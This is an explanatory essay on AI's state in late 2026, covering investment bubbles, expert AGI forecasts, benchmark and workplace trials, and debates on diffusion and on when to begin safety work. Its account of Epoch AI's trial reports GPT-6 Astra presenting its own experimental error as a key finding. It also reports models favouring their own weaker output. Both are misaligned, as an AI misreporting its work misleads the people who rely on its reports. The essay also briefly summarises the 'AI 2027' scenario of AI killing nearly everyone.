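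Stringham, whose firm helps companies adopt AI, compares doubts about AI's valuation with doubts about the internet's in 1996. The choice of year matters because the Nasdaq index's 2002 low was about 14% below its level at the end of 1996 but 78% below its 2000 peak. Investors in 1996 did not know that the peak was more than three years away, and nobody in 2026 can tell whether 1996 or 2000 is the better comparison.

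These precedents also leave out the failures. People remember the railway and internet booms partly because both technologies succeeded, while expert systems disappointed investors and then spread much less. After the railway and internet crashes, new owners could buy the railway lines and fiber-optic cables cheaply and run them at a profit, because they stayed useful for decades. AI chips go out of date within several years, though the buildings and power connections last longer.

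The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted by Pearl, expects most large models to disappear when investment stops, because running the data centers will be unprofitable. That seems too pessimistic about existing models. Their developers have already paid for training, and anyone can keep running a model whose weights have been published. CFG cites an OpenAI employee's figure that the price of using AI models fell 99% in 18 months. A crash would threaten the next generation of models more, because developers have not yet paid to train them.

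### What a fall in share prices measures

The simplest formula for the value of a share is

P = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's payout to shareholders, r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the rate at which they expect payouts to grow. Suppose a chip company will pay $3 a share, investors require 8% and they expect growth of 5%. The share is then worth 3 / 0.03, or $100. Any one of three changes would cut its value by a quarter, about as much as the chip index lost:

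| Change | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth falls from 5% to 4% | 3 / (0.08 − 0.04) | $75 |
| Required return rises from 8% to 9% | 3 / (0.09 − 0.05) | $75 |
| Next year's payout falls from $3 to $2.25 | 2.25 / (0.08 − 0.05) | $75 |

Investors might lower their growth forecasts because they think AI is reaching its limits or because voters oppose data centers. They might also demand a higher return because AI companies have borrowed heavily. Each of these can cause the same fall in prices, so a market fall cannot by itself show how much AI can still improve or how close it is to human-level ability. In November 2026, investors mostly cited construction, debt and returns, and models were improving quickly.

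A market fall is better evidence about the technology when customers are also leaving, as they did when companies gave up on expert systems. Even if customers stay, a fall can affect AI's later development. In Bank of America's survey, 52% of managers expected at least one of the largest data-center builders to announce a spending cut within six months. Large cuts would slow the growth in computing power, and AI might then improve more slowly even if its methods could still be improved a great deal. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish that slowdown from one caused by the methods' limits.

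## 2025–2026: whether present methods are close to human-level AI

By late 2026, several of the best-known researchers in AI expected human-level systems within about three years, while others of similar standing thought current methods still lacked an essential idea. These researchers meant different things by human-level AI, and some who expected it soon also thought something was missing.

### Researchers who think the goal is near

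Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shortened his forecast twice in 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he said AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck. In June he predicted it in three to five years, give or take a year, and in October in two to three years. Between June and October, the later end of his range moved from 2031 to 2029.

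Hassabis defines AGI strictly, as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He thinks that, unlike today's models, it would reason consistently and propose original ideas, as InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes his "Einstein Test" of whether a model trained only on what physicists knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Almost every human would fail this test, and a model's failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model.

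Part of his confidence comes from Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. In February 2026 the company reported a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, an earlier DeepMind model, at predicting how a drug molecule binds to a protein in the hardest cases. The gain is large, but it is weak evidence about general intelligence because the problem is narrow.

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has a lower standard. His "Minimal AGI" is an agent that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, and he places achievements like Einstein's in a later stage. On November 25, 2026, he gave Minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His date has barely moved since 2011, when he gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028. That was before deep learning's first big successes,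 so his forecast cannot have come from the current boom.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In an October 2024 essay, he defined it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone through a computer for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. It does not need a body. He wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that it might be one to two years away, which moved his earliest date to 2027. AI did gain one of the abilities he listed, proving unsolved theorems, by his original date.

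Amodei's main reason is that AI now speeds up AI research. In early November 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its new code, a headline that appears in Linford (2026), in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*. But programming is only part of research. If AI makes a fraction p of the work instant and leaves the rest unchanged, the pace rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

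If programming took 40% of researchers' time and AI did all of it instantly, research would go about 1.7 times as fast. In February 2026, Amodei put the actual speed-up at roughly 15–20%, which would mean that AI was saving 13–17% of researchers' time. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that evaluators said in November that Anthropic's pace had doubled. If they meant the pace of research as a whole, AI would have to be saving half the time, including much work that is not programming. Epoch AI has begun listing that work, with more than sixty tasks in the first version, and is rating how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Faster research does not guarantee equally faster progress, because later discoveries may be harder to make.

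Some people think AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI was here, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted. In November, the business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). "Jagged" means excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. Hassabis's definition of AGI excludes jagged systems.

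### Sutton and the bitter lesson

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behavior according to the rewards that follow. He is also known for a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", which argued from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The essay describes a sequence that has happened several times:

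1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program.
2. The program gets better, which encourages them to add more.
3. Progress levels off.
4. A method based on search or learning, which improves as computers get cheaper, overtakes the program.

Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter for researchers because the insights they worked hardest to build into their systems turned out to matter little, or even got in the way.

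Many people saw large language models as the bitter lesson's greatest success because they improve so predictably with scale. Sutton disagreed in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that because the models learn from text that people wrote, they are partly another way of building in human knowledge. Training teaches them what a person would say next, but not what will happen in the world after they act. Sutton wants agents that keep learning from the results of their own actions for as long as they run, as animals do.

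The success of reasoning models supports one half of this argument and counts against the other. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 relied heavily on trial and error. But the models first learned by imitating text, which Sutton considered a poor foundation. They also learn by trial and error only during training, and their weights do not change when customers use them.

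### Sutskever's return to research

Ilya Sutskever, a member of the AlexNet team and a co-founder of OpenAI, made a different case to Patel in November 2025. He divided recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, when companies could reliably improve their models by scaling up a known recipe. He expected a second age of research to follow, now with enormous computers. Soon after the interview he wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

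Sutskever thinks present methods fall short because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practices for programming contests for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. Most people would expect a better career from a student who also did well but practiced for only 100 hours. Developers train models much as the first student trains, which may be why models do brilliantly on tests but make odd mistakes in ordinary work. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to twenty years.

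### LeCun and models of the physical world

Yann LeCun became more committed to his position in 2026. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop "world models", systems that predict what would happen if a given action were taken in the present situation. A robot could use one to compare several ways of clearing a table and reject those that would knock a glass off. LeCun's version predicts a simplified description of the next moment, because predicting every pixel would waste effort on unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves.

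One of his arguments compares quantities of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

A language model trained on 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each has received 6 × 10^13 bytes, half as much data as a child receives through sight. LeCun concludes that text alone contains too little information for human-level intelligence. The comparison is weaker than it looks because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of the visual data is repetitive. Children blind from birth also develop normal intelligence without any visual data. That suggests people need less data than models do, which is closer to Sutskever's point than to LeCun's.

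He also argues that small errors compound, as they do for self-driving cars. A model that has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and never recovers, would complete 100 steps only 37% of the time. The long proofs of 2026 show that this reasoning fails where a computer can check each step, though it still fairly describes work that nobody checks.

### How far the forecasts overlap

Sutton's and Sutskever's arguments date from the autumn of 2025, so the results of 2026 are a test of them. The dated forecasts are closer together than the rhetoric:

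| Researcher | What the forecast is about | Forecast | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Typical human mental abilities | 65% before 2028 (November 2026) | By the end of 2027 |
| Amodei | Better than Nobel winners in most fields | Perhaps one to two years (January 2026) | 2027 or early 2028 |
| Hassabis | All human mental abilities | Two to three years (October 2026) | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
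| Sutskever | Learning as well as a person | Five to twenty years (November 2025) | 2030 to 2045 |
| LeCun | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade (October 2024) | By about 2034 |

Hassabis's latest date and Sutskever's earliest are only about a year apart. Both also believe today's models lack something. Hassabis expects researchers to develop it soon, while Sutskever allows that it could take much longer.

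### Rapid gains on well-specified tasks

Models improved very quickly in 2026 at tasks with a clear goal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by experimenting. Leading models scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March. By September its creators had measured GPT-6 Astra at 99.9%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). That score required a particularly powerful harness, the software that gives a model its tools. With the benchmark's standard harness, Astra scored 63%.

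Models also became better at operating ordinary computer programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, as 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Freelance work is a harder test because clients' instructions leave much unsaid. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) collected 240 real projects, such as animations, building designs and web applications, along with the work that paid professionals had delivered. Human judges compare an AI agent's version with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

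The highest share of freelance projects completed by an AI agent rose from 2.5% (6 projects) in October 2025 to 16% (about 38) eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The later agents could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, while another agent criticized their drafts as a demanding client would. Some of the gain may therefore come from better tools.

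### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI ran the most informative test of everyday office work by giving models its own staff's tasks. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the February 2026 trial that led to the project. The researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his job to AI agents, and they failed every task. Epoch then tested six models in October and published a new round on November 17.

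Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October method in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model got 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. It had its own workspace and Google account, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without human help. Staff scored the results against a list of what they would require from a colleague. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

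The October leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer or updated entrants met the employee standard on any task in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. But two Claude models analyzed a data center at the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

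Most of the failures were errors of judgment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the tested models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 made one too cluttered to read. In November, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

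A model can average 82% and still fail every task. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time, it would meet all 20 in about 2% of attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need to meet each requirement about 97% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how models' average scores could rise for a long time before they complete any task, and how they might then complete many within a short period.

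No model passed any task, but that result also depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops tasks as models master them, it will always look unsolved. The models also got only one attempt, whereas a new employee would get comments on a first draft. The trial is good evidence that the best models could not replace Epoch's researchers in November 2026, but much weaker evidence about how soon they will.

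### Continual learning

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it starts each new conversation with the same abilities, whereas a person who starts a job gets better at it for months. The model can reread notes from earlier sessions, but reading about a skill is different from having practiced it.

Epoch AI tested whether models learn from experience with a benchmark in which they repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported "little evidence of AI learning from experience" across the games. ARC-AGI-3 shows that models can work out new rules within one session, a related but easier skill because everything they have observed is still available to them.

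Games also show how new models can make up for the lack of continual learning. In six months, leading models went from struggling to win at all in the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The gains came from developers releasing better models, since no single model improved through practice. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of runs, while Mantell and Stewart put top human players at about 85%.

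In February 2026 Amodei argued that models might not need continual learning, because broad training and very long inputs could largely replace it. That is plausible for programming, where most of what a worker needs to know is in files. It is less convincing for jobs that depend on things people seldom write down, such as what a particular manager dislikes or why a project failed two years ago.

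### Reliability

A model that can do a task once may not do it every time. The *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), from the start-up Specific Labs, tests coding agents on ten problems from companies' private software, which the models cannot have seen in training. Each of eight combinations of model and harness attempted every problem eight times. The best combination, which used Fable 5.1, succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts (38.8%). Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the score is less than half of what leading models had reached a year earlier on a well-known public test of fixing software bugs.

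Models would be much more reliable if they noticed their mistakes. In LeCun's example, a 1% error rate leaves a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If the model caught and corrected nine out of ten of its errors, the effective rate would be 0.1% and the chance would be about 90%. That would require better judgment of its own work, but not a new kind of intelligence. At Epoch, however, the models judged their own work badly and preferred it to better alternatives. This weakness doesn't show in mathematics because the proof checker judges the work.

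### Physical skills

Robots have improved more slowly than chatbots, and LeCun sees this as a sign that language models do not understand the physical world. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that its robot had made espresso, folded laundry in unfamiliar homes and assembled boxes for hours at a time. The company trained it partly on its own attempts and on human corrections, which more than doubled the amount of work it finished on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. This supports Sutton's emphasis on learning from experience. But the robot's controller was developed from a model trained on images and text, so the result also suggests that such models are a useful starting point. The robot made coffee on only one machine, a much simpler task than skilled work such as wiring a house.

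Limits in what robots can do would not prove Amodei or Legg wrong, because Amodei's definition leaves out bodies and Legg's concerns mental work. Those limits matter more if human-level AI means doing every job, as it did for the researchers who answered the HLMI surveys.

### Interests on both sides

Company leaders benefit from predicting that human-level AI is near. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion in a stock-market debut that valued it at $1.5 trillion, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, according to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny*. Part of that valuation depends on investors expecting much more capable systems. But the critics also have commercial interests. LeCun's company aims to build an alternative to language models, Sutskever left OpenAI to found his own research company, and Sutton has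 worked since 2023 with Keen Technologies, a start-up pursuing AGI by reinforcement learning. Investors in all three companies are betting on the possibility that the large laboratories have missed something.

Results are a better test of a forecast than the interests behind it. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that most groups had expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor of one to three gives a range of 2028 to 2035, which includes LeCun's forecast and part of Sutskever's. However, nobody knows whether the rule holds over years, and progress was unusually fast during the 18 months Todd reviewed.

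### Why the results do not settle the argument

The rapid gains come mostly from tasks with checkable answers, while critics question how well AI can learn on the job, exercise judgment and understand the physical world. Optimists and critics can therefore both be right about the evidence they cite. The trials that cover judgment are small, and models change faster than researchers can repeat the trials.

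The phrase "present methods" is also vague. People who thought of scaling as bigger pre-training saw reasoning models as a new idea in 2024, but the companies that built them saw an extension of the same program. If a laboratory gave a language model lasting memory in 2027 and the model then matched human workers, Amodei could say that existing methods had been enough, and Sutskever could say that research had supplied the missing idea.

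Some results would still favor one view over the other. Those who expect AGI soon should predict a later date if models released in late 2027 still excel at mathematics and programming but fail nearly all of Epoch's open-ended tasks, or if the share of freelance projects that models complete levels off well below half. Amodei's argument in particular would be weaker if research inside the laboratories doubled in speed without a matching improvement in their models.

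Sutskever and Sutton should revise their views if a language model of the current type, without a new learning method, improved over months in an unfamiliar job as fast as a good new employee. It would weaken LeCun's case if robots built on such models learned household repairs from a few demonstrations, and strengthen it if a world model learned them that way with far less training data. Another famous proof would be much less informative, since both sides already accept that models can solve hard problems when a computer can check the answer.

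## How judgments of AI's stage shape plans for the coming decades

People who agree about what AI can do in late 2026 can still have very different expectations for the coming decades, because they disagree about how quickly new abilities change the economy. Two publications from April 2025 became the standard statements of the slow and fast views. Both have since been clarified or revised, and lawmakers have to write rules without knowing which view is closer to the truth.

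### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve. They call AI "normal" because they think that people can keep control of it, as they do of other tools, and that institutions will shape its effects. The term does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

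They divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages, each with its own speed limit. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's talk for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a method | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
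| Innovation | Companies build products with it | An AI code editor | Making a capable model reliable enough to use |
| Adoption | People start using the products | Individuals making simple apps | Learning new habits and which mistakes to expect |
| Diffusion | Organizations and laws adapt | Extreme personalization | Changes that many people have to agree on |

Self-driving cars show how the second stage can delay the rest. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by practice, since better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But their progress took more than two decades because engineers had to make each round of driving safe before attempting a larger one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences or workers' knowledge is not written down.

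Their argument does not require AI progress to stall. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that interest in the essay had surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5, and that readers who came to it for that reason might have misunderstood it. The later stages still remain after a better model is released, so in their view neither a poor release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind.

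Critics find this reasoning insufficient. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that it does not follow that AI resembles past technologies. Both views predict a gradual start. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that AI cannot be treated as normal if it advances as much as he expects. His objection therefore depends on the forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor consider irrelevant.

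Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", was surprised that the essay barely discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation or the need to test products on real customers. But they conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. That is a large concession, because several AI companies are working toward self-improvement.

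### "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote "AI 2027" with Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional American company month by month. The company's coding agents are unreliable in 2025, but they improve enough to speed up its research by about 50% in early 2026 and fourfold by March 2027. By September its AI researchers are making progress fifty times as fast as people alone could, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at every mental task, arrives by December. The story has two endings, one in which the AI kills nearly everyone and another in which people slow down in time to keep control.

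Automating research shortens the time needed for each remaining discovery. Suppose three more discoveries are needed, each of which would take human researchers two years. If AI speeds up the work on them by factors of 4, 10 and 50, they take 6 months, 2.4 months and about two weeks, for a total of about nine months instead of six years.

If each discovery also needs a year of use by customers before researchers can start on the next, the total becomes about three years and nine months. Infinitely fast research would then save only nine months. Much of the dispute is about how much of the process AI cannot speed up. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the same issue by asking what follows if nobody can develop AGI "in an ivory tower".

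The year in the title of *AI 2027* was never its authors' central estimate. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 joint statement by members of both teams, gives three authors' median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply.

| | April 2025 | November 2025 |
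|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

The authors then shifted back to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had found the scenario farfetched in early 2025, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

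*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated in August that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some predictions had not come true at all. For example, China had not merged its AI projects, and a survey the update used to track public attention to AI showed no increase.

They also tried a new way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If the speed-up is u, they assume that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months for u − 1, and a speed-up of 20 when the automated coder arrives. So u − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. Only the present speed-up varies in the table.

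| Speed-up in August 2026 | Basis | Doublings needed | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's guess | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its staff | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

People who disagree fourfold about how much AI helps programmers today therefore get dates two and a half years apart. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because methods based on time horizons, revenue and speed-ups gave him nearly the same answer. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three and, according to the update, existing views may have influenced such choices.

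The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. This assumption makes the forecasts clearer but leaves out one of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most important.

### What the two teams agree on

The joint statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years but found none. Both teams thought that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, it would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their framework would have failed in that case, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

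Some of the shared predictions can already be checked. Both teams thought AI might match human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps including the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra matched human experts on those games in September 2026, with a powerful harness. Both teams also expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. If mathematics and computer science count as science, they were too cautious, because Claude discovered the core of a faster 3-SAT algorithm in October 2026.

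Both teams made the same predictions, so neither result favors one over the other. Only evidence about the later stages can show which team is closer to right, such as whether companies take a few years or a generation to reorganize around AI.

### Electrification and the factory

"The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 article by the economist Paul David, provides the best-known evidence for slow diffusion. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920 and three-quarters by 1929. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose sharply only in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's station opened. David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of that rise.

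Factory owners had reasons to wait. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. They saved some fuel but still had to run the whole system when only a few machines were in use. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-story factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

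Redesigning factories around electric motors meant new buildings, and the old ones were often still profitable. Electricity also became cheap only as large utilities spread. Companies need to invest much less to use AI, since they can reach a new model through computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that redesigning jobs and responsibilities took longer than installing motors. David's history supports them, but it cannot show how long that redesign takes when the equipment is available immediately.

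The forty-year delay also depends on the starting date. Good alternating-current motors for factories did not exist in 1882, and counting from their arrival around 1890 shortens the delay to about thirty years. The starting date matters even more for AI, because forty years after the Dartmouth workshop was 1996, while forty years after AlexNet would be 2052 and forty years after ChatGPT would be 2062.

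The roboticist Rodney Brooks generalizes from electricity, air travel, container shipping and older examples, each of which he says needed over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. These examples are useful warnings against predictions of sudden change, but they are weak evidence about a technology that might do some of the reorganizing itself, as "AI 2027" predicts.

### The productivity J-curve

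Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021) why a useful technology can seem to lower productivity at first. Companies that adopt it spend time on training and developing new methods. Official statistics count the cost of this work but mostly leave out what it creates, because new methods are not a product or a machine.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For three years, ten of them redesign the company's work around AI, and the new methods they develop are worth as much as the units those ten would have made. In the fourth year, all 100 work in production, and the new methods raise output by 12%.

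| Year | Workers making products | Measured output | Output including new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1–3 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 112 | 112 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, stays low for three years and then jumps by 24%, although the company never became less productive. The later figures also slightly overstate the gain, because 3 of the 12 extra units are what the 30 units invested in new methods would earn at an ordinary return of 10% a year. Only the other 9 are a true gain in productivity.

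Brynjolfsson and his colleagues adjusted American productivity figures for this kind of investment in computer hardware and software, and their estimate for the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official one.

The J-curve is easy to misuse as a defense of AI spending. If the ten workers had produced nothing of value, the statistics for years 1 to 3 would be the same. Weak productivity growth during a boom is therefore consistent with both a technology that will raise productivity later and one that will disappoint, as expert systems did.

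### How much people and companies use AI

About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market release, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this compares a free website with an expensive machine and ignores how much people use each. According to Narayanan's slides, AI's share of American working hours is only 0.5–3.5%. Before GPT-5 began selecting a model automatically, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose a "thinking" model on any given day.

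Estimates of how many companies use AI vary with the question asked. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 reports that 88% of organizations used AI in 2025, based on a business survey that counts an organization if it has one use in one department. The US Census Bureau asked a broad sample of firms, most of them small, whether they used AI to produce goods or services. About 3.7% said yes in autumn 2023 and roughly 10% two years later.

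Use of agents was much lower than use of AI in general. The AI Index found that agent use was below 10% in nearly every business function, such as marketing or manufacturing. Gartner's later figure of 17% is consistent with this because it counts organizations that have deployed agents anywhere in the organization.

The Census figures allow a rough comparison with electricity. When adoption follows an S-curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor each year. For electric power in factories, that ratio rose from about 1:19 in 1899 to 1:1 around 1920, tripling roughly every eight years. For AI among American firms, it rose from 1:26 to 1:9, nearly tripling in two years.

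By this measure, AI is spreading more than three times as fast as factory electrification did. But the electrification figures measure the share of power, which is closer to the share of working hours than to the share of firms. Generative AI was used in 0.5–3.5% of working hours in 2024, which puts it at or before the stage that electric motors had reached in 1899.

Revenue is a better guide to how intensively customers use AI, because heavy users pay more. Lifland and his co-authors report that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, though they expect it to slow. That growth is hard to reconcile with very slow diffusion in every industry. It may reflect the special position of programming, where workers already do everything on a computer and can test the results. Medicine looks closer to the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In surveys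 by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

### The panel's ratings for 2040

Between 2025 and 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts raised their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 out of 10, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

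Most of the experts who chose 8 expect AI to take effect faster than electricity did. The panel was rating AI's effect by 2040, only 18 years after ChatGPT, while electricity took about forty years to transform factories. The average of about 8 therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems to, even though they also compare AI to electricity.

The probabilities are also spread widely around the average. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 (comparable to agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (comparable to the rise of humans). If each level had ten times the impact of the one below, the 11% chance of level 10 would account for about 80% of the expected impact. Someone who plans for the average would prepare for a technology comparable to electricity, while someone who weighs outcomes by their impact would concentrate on level 10, even though it is the least likely of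 the three.

### When to begin safety work

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People had not yet landed there, so there was nothing useful to do. He also thought that talk of killer robots distracted from the nearer problem of job losses.

Stuart Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. AI companies were already spending heavily to reach human-level AI, while nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars. Russell also asked whether people who discovered an asteroid on course to hit Earth in fifty years would call it too soon to worry.

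Narayanan and Kapoor use an asteroid to make the opposite point. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid named YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements soon resolved the uncertainty. They think the danger of AI pursuing harmful goals on a catastrophic scale is uncertain in the same way, so more research could show whether it is real. Russell's asteroid is already known to be on course to hit the Earth, so his comparison assumes the danger is real, which his opponents dispute. Both comparisons still favor starting research early.

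When to start safety research depends on how long it takes as well as on when human-level AI arrives. If the research takes ten years and people want a 90% chance of finishing it first, they need to start ten years before the date by which human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, that date was 2027 for high-level machine intelligence, so the research would have needed to start in 2017, two years after Ng's remark.

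A stronger form of Ng's position is that early research may suit the wrong technology. Nobody in 2015 could study the large language models that now matter most. Some early work proved useful anyway. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including several concerned with safety, showed how to train a program from people's judgments of which of two behaviors was better. Developers later used this method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. But both teams behind the joint statement agreed that nobody had solved alignment, the task of making AI behave as people intend.

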